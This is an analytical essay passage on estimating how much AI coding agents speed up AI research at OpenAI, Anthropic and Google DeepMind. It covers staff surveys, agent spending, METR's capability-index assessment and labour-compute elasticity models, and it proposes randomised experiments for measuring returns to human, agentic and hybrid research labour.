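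In its November survey, OpenAI instead asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. Such trade-offs are easier to interpret than productivity estimates. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without them, each person gets 1/0.6 times as much done, an uplift of 1.67. Since agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher, an eight-hour agent-workday added about as much as one hour of human work.

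The two answers also give an estimate of how much labour matters relative to compute. Suppose losing 40% of the staff is as bad as losing 30% of the compute. If σ between labour and compute is 1, then 0.6^(1−γ) = 0.7^γ, and the weight on labour, 1−γ, is 0.41. If σ is 0.5, the weight is 0.39. OpenAI's spending on salaries and research compute in 2024 also implied a weight of 0.41.

The match is partly luck, because the survey is hypothetical and the two medians may come from different people. Respondents may also have been reluctant to name a large share of their colleagues, which would make labour look more valuable than it is. But this estimate of the weights is one of very few that don't assume companies minimise their costs, and it is lower than Greenblatt's 0.55.

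### What companies' purchases of agents reveal

A company's spending gives some evidence about returns to research labour. If OpenAI buys agents until an extra dollar spent on them returns only a dollar, the ratio of the output elasticities of agentic and human labour equals the ratio of its spending on each. The same relationship holds for labour and compute. At an average of $11,000 a day for agents and $4,000 for a researcher, a 1% increase in agentic labour would add 2.75 times as much to research as a 1% increase in staff.

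But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If running them costs a quarter of the list price, average spending falls to $2,750 a day and the ratio falls from 2.75 to 0.69. The same usage records therefore make agentic labour look either much more important than human labour or somewhat less important, depending on what the models cost to run, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

The right price for an agent-hour depends on what else the company could do with the chips. If it is turning customers away, each agent-hour costs it nearly the full list price in lost sales. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, an agent-hour costs little more than the electricity. If researchers would otherwise run experiments on them, the price should equal the value of those experiments.

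OpenAI's records from August suggest that idle chips are rare. After the company tightened security around its Astra models, the chip allocation for reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers so quickly found other uses for most of the chips, although the shift was between training workloads rather than between experiments and agents.

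Individual researchers may not be charged for using agents. A researcher with no budget limit has a reason to start another agent whenever it might help at all, so the last agent-hour could be worth far less than it costs the company. This is most likely among the heaviest users, who account for much of the average. A company that sells agents also has reasons unrelated to research output to encourage its staff to use them, such as finding faults before customers do.

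OpenAI would struggle to balance its spending precisely while agent use doubles every month, because researchers are still learning what to delegate and managers set budgets and hiring plans months ahead. If the most profitable level of use were four times the current level, today's spending would understate the returns to agents.

A spending total also doesn't give the total benefit, because earlier agent-hours are usually worth more than the last one. The staff survey allows a rough comparison of benefit and cost. An uplift of 1.67 means that agents add two-thirds of a researcher's work, worth about $2,700 a day if a researcher costs $4,000 a day. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, which would leave OpenAI a net gain of only about $300. At a quarter of the list price, they would cost $600, and their work would be worth more than four times that.

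The rising share of spending on agents does not by itself show that they substitute for people. The reasoning that Whitfill and Wu applied to chips and researchers would support that conclusion only if the same labour had become cheaper, but agents have changed in what they can do as well as in price. A company will spend more on an agent that can do a new kind of task, even if it is a poor substitute for the people doing everything else.

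## Whether measured AI progress has sped up, and how much is due to AI labour

Agent use, code and spending are inputs to AI research. To measure its output, several companies track a capability index like Epoch AI's. If agents speed up research, the index should climb more steeply than before. METR found a steeper climb at Anthropic in 2026 and guessed that AI caused most of the change, while Google DeepMind found no significant change in its own pace.

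### What an index point measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a·(C−D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates these values together from the scores of many models. With a = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 points higher scores 73%, and one 30 points higher scores 95%. Once models score 95%, the benchmark can hardly distinguish better ones, but a harder benchmark can. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks are used to place the two on the same scale.

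The index's zero and unit are conventions, so a model that scores 160 isn't 7% more capable than one that scores 150. Rates of progress are easier to compare. If the index rises 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, progress was twice as fast in the second year, whatever the zero and unit, provided that a point represents the same gain in capability across the scale.

The slope can measure research output because the index seems to track the logarithm of efficiency. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, the index rises about 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, so a straight line means that efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. But models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute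 multiplied by the gains from better methods. Measuring software progress therefore requires subtracting the contribution of growing training compute from the slope.

Two models with nearly the same score on an index of general benchmarks can also differ greatly in their value to researchers. Anthropic's August risk report describes Model 2, which the company kept for internal use. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2's lead on Anthropic's index was only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. Yet it scored far above the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills that Model 2 didn't need for its work.

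### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually close access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR researchers. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

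The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and then continued at its old pace.

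The internal models make it hard to explain the change as a single jump, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. Mythos replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest model family, so a jump would be expected if the company had simply trained a bigger model. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so a jump of roughly four points would account for one year's difference between a slope 1.63 times as steep and one 1.9 times as steep. This hardly changes the account of the past year, but a forecaster who mistakes the jump for a steeper slope will predict about four points too many for each future year.

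dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are different versions of models that Anthropic released on the same dates. If so, the chart contains fewer independent data points than it appears to.

The measured change is large enough to warrant caution. If a point on Anthropic's index represents the same gain in effective compute as a point on Epoch's, the earlier slope corresponds to roughly tenfold growth in effective compute each year and the recent slope to roughly 85-fold growth, because doubling the slope squares the annual growth factor. More likely, the relationship between points and compute has changed, perhaps because reinforcement learning now raises benchmark scores with less compute than pretraining did.

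### A speed-up that OpenAI had earlier

The best rival explanation centres on reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts, argues that the Epoch index for the industry's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025, even in public data.

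Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain why OpenAI's progress sped up that year. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether agents explain Anthropic's later speed-up, since Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If each company's rate of progress doubled once, progress in the industry's best models has not sped up twice.

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account. When OpenAI held the lead, its models set a high starting point for the industry, so Anthropic's later rise looks smaller when measured against all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

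Growth across the whole industry can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

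Statistical tests can help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. Epoch AI fits several curves to capability data, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate trends for reasoning and other models, and an exponential. But a break in October 2025 looks the same in the index whether agents, a new training method or more experiments caused it, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

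### Where the 80% comes from

METR guessed, rather than calculated, that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports one part of METR's reasoning, which is that it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. The 80% applies to why progress was still fast in October 2026. This partly answers nostalgebraist, because reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI labour could have kept it going.

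Readers can't check that answer because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing so much to AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The 80% is therefore best treated as the opinion of a few well-informed people.

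Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

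AI's share of any speedup matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work plausibly explains the speedup better than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

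### How much labour a doubling would take

If AI labour alone doubled the pace of progress, each researcher must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra's calculation first separates software progress from growth in training compute. Suppose software progress used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute grows no faster than before. Software progress then has to become three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 times for software progress, because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

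Labour is also only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and compute stays on its old path, the uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, it has to be 3.5 to 7.4.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that, after several months of this, the uplift needed today may be about 10, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

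These figures are much higher than Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which is based on Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. Newer models may explain some of the gap. The staff reports add little support, because people's estimates of their own speed have been unreliable. A simpler explanation is that labour caused only part of the speed-up.

### Counting research compute separately

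In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a reply to METR posted on November 28, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from the compute researchers use for experiments.

The argument uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 · K^0.45, where L is research labour and K is research compute. If AI multiplies labour by a factor u, there are more ideas to test, so an extra unit of compute adds u^0.55 times as much progress as before. If the company can buy compute at a constant price, and values each extra unit of progress equally, it keeps buying until an extra unit of compute adds only as much progress as it used to. This happens when compute has also grown by a factor of u,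 which restores the old ratio of labour to compute.

Progress then rises by a factor of u^0.55 · u^0.45 = u. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the rise and compute for 45%. Tadepalli multiplies METR's 80% by labour's 55%, which gives 44% for AI. The factors below multiply to METR's 1.9.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | 44% | 1.33 |
| Extra research compute | 36% | 1.26 |
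| Everything else | 20% | 1.14 |

The split also lowers the uplift needed to explain the data. To produce Cotra's software speed-up of 2 to 3, labour and compute would each have to rise only 2- to 3-fold above their old trends, whereas labour alone would have to rise 4- to 9-fold. The lower requirement is consistent with Kwa's estimate.

AI's share depends on the weight given to labour. OpenAI's 2024 budget and its staff survey both implied a labour weight of about 0.41, which would reduce AI's share to 33%. A reader's guesses about Anthropic implied a weight of 0.71, which would make it 57%.

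Tadepalli's most important assumption is that compute has a constant price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli thinks it is probably false. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers, so each additional chip is likely to cost more than the last. The company would then add less compute than it would at a constant price, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. The same model with rising costs gives the following shares.

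| Rise in the cost of an extra unit when research compute doubles | AI's part of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

A cost increase of only 15% per doubling brings AI's share back to half, so the claim that AI accounts for less than half is fragile. But compute still accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration in every row. If labour and compute are complements, the company has more reason to add compute even at a high price. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that, in that case, AI's share of the joint effect stays under 75% even if costs quadruple with each doubling.

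Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to reallocate its chips quickly enough. AI could be credited with 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very unlikely, because allocating compute is one of the main decisions a frontier company makes. Some staff told METR that they were trying many more experiments at once, and one said that only ideas and compute, no longer code, limited their work. These remarks suggest that additional compute was valuable, but they don't establish how much Anthropic added.

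We don't know whether research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But fourfold annual growth that was already under way can't explain a break in the trend, because it is part of the trend. The split in the first table requires research compute to be 1.67 times its trend level. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have needed to grow about 6.7-fold in the past year to reach that level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but the argument depends on how that allocation changed, which a single snapshot can't show.

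The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect of AI. Suppose Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI helped its researchers come up with more ideas worth testing. Without AI, the company would have had neither the agents nor the extra chips, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the combined effect of both. Tadepalli's method credits AI only with what it would have added if compute had stayed on its old path. Forecasters who expect companies to keep buying chips freely can use the first definition, but predicting progress with a fixed stock of chips, the case that matters for a software-driven explosion, requires the second.

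### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of the company's research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

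A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on November 29. Both statements can be true. Because ideas get harder to find, a company needs ever more research input to keep its index rising at the same rate. Suppose input has to triple each year, and new staff and chips only double it. If agents multiply it by the remaining 1.5, they are a major factor in the year's gains, but the index still rises at the same rate, so the research speed-up is still 1.

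A steady index is therefore weak evidence that agents contribute little. It is stronger evidence against a large speed-up, but only to the extent that the index includes the company's latest internal models and the benchmarks are hard enough for them.

OpenAI has its own version of the index, the OpenAI ECI, which its November report groups with code changes and experiments as a measure of output. The report treats agent use as an input. In September, OpenAI had said agents were meaningfully accelerating its research. Nostalgebraist reads the public data as showing that OpenAI's slope doubled in 2024 and then stayed roughly constant. If that is right, the enormous growth in OpenAI's agent use in 2026 has not yet produced a second increase in the slope, at least in released models.

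The difference between the companies is probably partly real and partly due to measurement. Anthropic may have better agents or use them more effectively, and it may also have been catching up on a method that OpenAI already had. The choice of baseline can hide a speed-up or create the appearance of one. A company whose slope doubled in 2024 will show no acceleration if its baseline begins in 2025, while METR's baseline for Anthropic covers the 19 months just before the break in Anthropic's trend. The indices may also use different benchmarks, and developers differ in how closely they tune models to them. There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress really accelerated, but other companies may not have accelerated as much.

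### Why a trend cannot identify an elasticity

Even a perfectly measured speed-up would leave the returns to labour unknown. Suppose a company's software progress becomes twice as fast while its labour rises to four times the old trend and its research compute to twice the old trend. Writing e_L and e_K for the output elasticities of labour and compute, and assuming that they stay constant:

e_L · ln 4 + e_K · ln 2 = ln 2

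Dividing by ln 2 gives 2·e_L + e_K = 1. This equation holds if the elasticities for labour and compute are, respectively, 0.5 and 0, 0.25 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. The data therefore fit equally well whether it is extra labour or extra compute that has no effect.

More years of the same trend don't help separate the effects of labour and compute. If labour always grows twice as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, every year gives the same equation. Tadepalli's argument implies that this problem is worst at well-run companies, because a company that always matches its compute to its labour never produces an observation in which one changes while the other stays fixed.

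Model quality further complicates the estimate because it is both a result of research and an input to it. A better model raises the index and also provides better agents, so an hour of agent labour in October 2026 gets more research done than an hour a year earlier. Counting labour in constant units therefore requires an estimate of how much better the agents have become at research. If that estimate comes from the index, the same index measures both research output and labour input. Faster progress could then be the cause of the increase in labour, its effect, or both.

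Other inputs to AI progress are increasing alongside AI labour. Epoch AI warns that better data may account for most software progress, and that relaxing some assumptions behind existing estimates could change them by almost a factor of ten. A company that spends more on data while its agents improve will seem to be getting high returns from the agents.

The same ambiguity affects what METR's result implies about compute bottlenecks. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and this effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than expected. On the second, Davidson argues that labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views of bottlenecks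 but not a later shortage.

That inference depends on what happened to research compute. If compute stayed on its old trend, then with equal weights and σ = 0.5, extra labour can at most double research input, and so at most double software progress. In that case, if better methods are arriving 2.5 times as fast at Anthropic, σ must be above 0.5. But if research compute also rose to 1.67 times its old trend, the limit rises from 2 to 3.3 times, and σ could still be 0.5.

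## What data would identify the elasticities

Separating the effects of labour and compute requires observations in which one changes while the other stays fixed, and nobody has published any from frontier training work. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal data would record how AI systems perform on real training problems and show the returns to spending on agentic, human and hybrid labour. Estimating σ also requires testing each type of labour at several levels of research compute.

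### The missing dataset

Each entry in such a dataset would be a project that a company was about to start anyway, such as making a data filter cheaper or finding out why a reinforcement learning run has stopped improving. The company would pick projects at random from its queue, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its expected cost, so that the sample reflects how the company spends money. Using projects that nobody has begun also means that no answer is available in advance to the people or models working on them.

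The company would then randomly assign each project a total labour budget, the share of that budget to spend on agents, and a compute budget for experiments. An agent share of zero is human labour and a share of 100% is agentic labour. Hybrid labour needs several shares in between, since it ranges from a researcher who occasionally asks an agent for help to one who supervises fifty of them.

| What to record | Why |
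|---|---|
| Active hours of each person | Spending alone mixes up hours and salaries |
| Calendar time | Separates faster work from more workers |
| Agents' tokens, with list price and running cost | Gives the quantity of agentic labour and what the company really pays for it |
| GPU-hours for experiments and for agents, separately | The first are research compute, the second labour |
| Model version and scaffold | A token from a better model may do more research |
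| Researchers' skill and knowledge of the code | A strong team could otherwise pass for a high return |
| Every attempt, including failures | Counting only successes overstates returns |
| Result at larger scale | Some gains vanish in bigger models, and others appear only there |

Skill is the hardest of these to record. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests using salaries or compute budgets to estimate how researchers' performance varies. Salaries might work here, but compute budgets would not, because the experiment sets them.

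Retesting at larger scale would probably cost more than everything else, but leaving it out would bias the results. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. On a logarithmic scale, a dataset of small runs would therefore capture less than half of the progress. A company could limit the cost by retesting a random sample of changes, as long as the sample included some that had looked useless in small models.

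### An estimating equation

Let Y be a project's result, such as the percentage by which it raises training efficiency. Let k and l be the logarithms of compute and labour, each measured relative to a baseline budget, so that both are zero at the baseline. For the CES function, a good approximation near the baseline is:

ln Y = a + λ · [γ·k + (1−γ)·l + ½ · ((σ−1)/σ) · γ(1−γ) · (k−l)²] + e

Here, a reflects the project's difficulty and e is chance. As before, γ is the weight on compute and λ reflects the losses from working in parallel. The part in square brackets approximates ln F, the logarithm of research input. Its last term is zero when σ is 1. The term is negative when labour and compute are complements, so a project loses output if it has a lot of one and little of the other.

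A regression of ln Y on k, l and (k−l)² gives three coefficients, b_K, b_L and b₂, from which the parameters follow:

λ = b_K + b_L

γ = b_K/λ

(σ−1)/σ = 2·λ·b₂/(b_K·b_L)

This also makes it clear why varying labour alone can't reveal σ. If compute always stays at the baseline, k is zero and the equation becomes:

ln Y = a + λ(1−γ)·l + ½ · λ · ((σ−1)/σ) · γ(1−γ) · l²

The model has three unknowns, λ, γ and σ. An experiment that varies only labour can estimate just two coefficients, the slope and the curvature, however many levels of labour it includes. Twice the curvature coefficient divided by the slope equals γ(σ−1)/σ, where γ is the compute weight. If that value is −0.5, σ could be 0.33 with γ = 0.25, 0.5 with γ = 0.5, or 0.62 with γ = 0.8. These three combinations fit the data equally well but predict different effects from buying more chips. Raising labour and compute in the same proportion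 is even less informative, because k−l is then always zero and only λ can be estimated.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company tries each type of labour at two levels of spending and two compute budgets. The table gives invented figures for the average rise in training efficiency per project.

| Labour | $10,000 of labour, 1,000 GPU-hours | $40,000, 1,000 GPU-hours | $10,000, 4,000 GPU-hours | $40,000, 4,000 GPU-hours |
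|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Agentic | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| Hybrid | 3.0% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 8.7% |

With 1,000 GPU-hours, quadrupling human labour raises the result from 2.0% to 2.9%, an elasticity of ln(2.9/2.0)/ln(4), or 0.27. With 4,000 GPU-hours, it raises the result from 2.9% to 6.1%, an elasticity of 0.54. The elasticity is higher with more compute, so labour and compute are complements.

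The size of that difference gives σ. The coefficient b₂ is the negative of the difference between the two elasticities, divided by 2·ln(4), or −0.097. b_L is the first elasticity minus b₂·ln(4), or 0.40. Compute had the same effect as labour in this row, so b_K is also 0.40 and λ is 0.80. Then (σ−1)/σ is 2 × 0.80 × (−0.097)/(0.40 × 0.40), or −0.97, and σ is 0.51.

| Labour | Elasticity of labour with 1,000 GPU-hours | With 4,000 GPU-hours | λ | σ |
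|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Agentic | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Hybrid labour has the highest elasticity when compute is scarce, and human labour has the highest when compute is plentiful. A benchmark with generous compute would therefore rank them wrongly for a company that is short of chips. But the relevant measure for a manager deciding what to buy is the gain per dollar, which is highest for hybrid labour at both compute budgets. An extra $30,000 of hybrid labour adds 2.1 percentage points with the small budget and 3.9 with the large one, compared with 0.9 and 3.2 for human labour.

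Noise would make these estimates expensive. Suppose the results of similar projects typically differ by a factor of 2.3, as people's times on METR's tasks do. Showing that σ for human labour is below 1 would then take about 77 projects in each cell, or 308 in all, and cost about $9.6 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. If each researcher worked under all four conditions and this halved the spread, about 77 projects in total would be enough. Distinguishing hybrid labour's σ of 0.85 from 1 would take more than 10,000 projects.

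Widening the range of compute budgets would help more than adding projects. The quantity used to estimate σ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the range, so it would be three times as large with a 64-fold range as with a fourfold one, and the company would need only a ninth as many projects. The approximation is no longer accurate over a range that wide, so the company would have to fit the full CES function.

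### Experiments outside and inside the companies

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. They also propose testing how well discoveries from small training runs hold up in large ones. They concede that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

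Outside groups can publish everything and choose their own experimental conditions, and a well-funded group could run a few hundred small projects. But they can't sample a company's real projects, and their participants don't know the company's code. They are best placed to estimate σ for small experiments.

Companies could run the same kind of trial with work they already do. When teams request more chips than a company has, it could hold a lottery among the requests just above and below the cut-off. The company would lose little by doing this, because managers are by definition nearly indifferent between those projects. It could also raise the agent budgets of randomly chosen teams. Nobody would then have to give up AI, which is what drove developers out of METR's second trial. Combining the two lotteries gives the four cells of the worked example.

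Teams would probably get round the rules. A team that loses the chip lottery may borrow chips from another, and colleagues share what they learn. To correct for borrowing, the company can record each team's actual chip use and use the lottery result as an instrument for it, so that the estimate relies only on differences the lottery caused. Shared discoveries are harder to correct for, because they make the two groups' results more alike and hide part of the effect. Randomising whole groups of related teams would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

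Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but expect this to be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of people. Agents don't refuse an assigned condition or remember the previous attempt. An average run of Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 in TasteVal, so 308 runs would cost about $87,000. This would measure σ for AI agents, which may differ from σ for people.

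The cheapest proposed option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The three answers are just enough to calculate all three parameters. Suppose a manager answers 25% more, 25% more and 70% more. Then λ is ln(1.7)/ln(2), or 0.77, and σ is 0.52. If the last answer were 56% instead, σ would be 1. Few managers could reliably tell those two cases apart, so the survey would be most useful with many respondents and as a forecast to compare with a later experiment.

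### OpenAI's restrictions as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes one input for reasons unrelated to the research. A late delivery of chips or a long power failure could be one. OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the closest public example.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Chip use for reinforcement learning with Astra models fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the difference.

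The event is useful because its cause had little to do with which research was going well. The best way to use it would be to compare teams that depended on Astra training with teams that did not. The second group gained chips, 17.2% on average, so the first group's compute fell by about 65% relative to the second's. If the first group's output had fallen by, say, 35% relative to the second's, the output elasticity of compute would be ln(0.65)/ln(0.35), or 0.41. OpenAI has not published output figures by team.

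The event provides almost no evidence about returns for the company as a whole. If OpenAI's figures cover all the chips in question, Astra training used about a quarter of them and the total fell by only 2%. With an elasticity of 0.4, research output would fall by less than 1%, which is too little to detect. Any effect on finished models would also take months to appear, and much else would have changed by then.

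Labour changed at the same time. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes an overhaul of the company's research and training systems, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it shifted resources towards safety. If the affected teams lost people as well as chips, a comparison would attribute the effects of both losses to the chips. Even if they lost only chips, the comparison would give the elasticity of compute, not σ. To estimate σ, OpenAI would have to check whether teams with more labour per chip suffered more from the same percentage cut in chips, and assume that the teams were otherwise similar.

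The event is some evidence against the objection that Anthropic could not have reallocated its chips quickly enough for Tadepalli's argument to hold. OpenAI redirected most of a large block of chips within a week, which makes it less likely that practical obstacles would delay such a reallocation for a year. However, OpenAI moved the chips only between training workloads.

A lasting change in price would be more informative than a short pause. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* that OpenAI's new monitoring added 20% to computing costs. If that increase applied to all research compute and wages stayed the same, a cost-minimising company would reduce useful compute per researcher by 9% if σ were 0.5 and by 31% if σ were 2. This is Whitfill and Wu's method, applied to a price change of known size and cause. The increase probably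 covers only some workloads, so the real effect would be smaller and harder to detect.

### Problems that randomisation does not solve

**Adding up different kinds of output.** A faster training program, a cleaner dataset and a better evaluation have no common unit. One way to add them up is to estimate how much frontier training compute each would save in reaching the same performance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, and rate this as moderately to highly feasible. But savings can overlap. If two teams each find a 10% improvement by fixing the same weakness, the company gains 10%, not 21%, so it has to test the changes together before crediting either. An evaluation saves no compute directly, and its value depends on the later decisions it improves. To value one, a company could ask the teams that use its results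 how many GPU-hours they would give up to keep it.

**Short-run and long-run returns.** An experiment lasting a few weeks can estimate λ, γ and σ. It cannot estimate φ, the exponent for how past discoveries affect new ones, because the stock of discoveries barely changes in that time. Since r depends on φ, the experiment cannot estimate r either. If λ is 0.8, quadrupling research input triples the pace of progress at first. If φ is also zero, that pace has halved by the time efficiency has doubled, because ideas have become harder to find.

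Cunningham and colleagues estimate r directly by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, which avoids estimating φ. This works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it fails during an acceleration, when r matters most. A better experiment would run in rounds, each starting from the best recipe of the last, and measure how much progress the same budget produces in each round, with separate sequences for people and agents. Cunningham and colleagues list fast-diminishing returns to agents' work on algorithms among the best evidence against an acceleration, and a single round could not detect such a decline.

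Duplicated effort lowers the elasticity. If two agents each find five improvements, but two of them are found by both, doubling the labour raises the total from five to eight, an elasticity of 0.68. Testing the agents separately and adding their results would give an elasticity of 1. Experimenters therefore have to put different numbers of workers on the same project and count distinct improvements.

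The usual model may mislead at extreme scales. Ho and Whitfill point out that it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress in five minutes. They mention an alternative by Philip Trammell, in which research effort and the existing quality of the software are complements, so a sudden large increase in labour soon stops helping. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate, because it has another parameter that matters only at levels of labour far above what any company has had.

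**From a project to a company.** When compute becomes scarce, a company can drop the projects that need the most of it, which no single project can do. The company's σ should therefore be higher than the average σ of its projects. Other effects work in the opposite direction. A lottery that gives one team more chips takes them from another, so it doesn't measure what would happen if every team had more. A well-supplied team's gains may also depend on a slow approval process that could handle one fast team but not fifty. Only a change across a whole company would include all these effects, and there are very few frontier companies to compare.

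Companies also learn from outsiders. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a component of language models that came largely from computer vision. An estimate that counts only a company's own labour will attribute to that labour some progress that came from other people's ideas.

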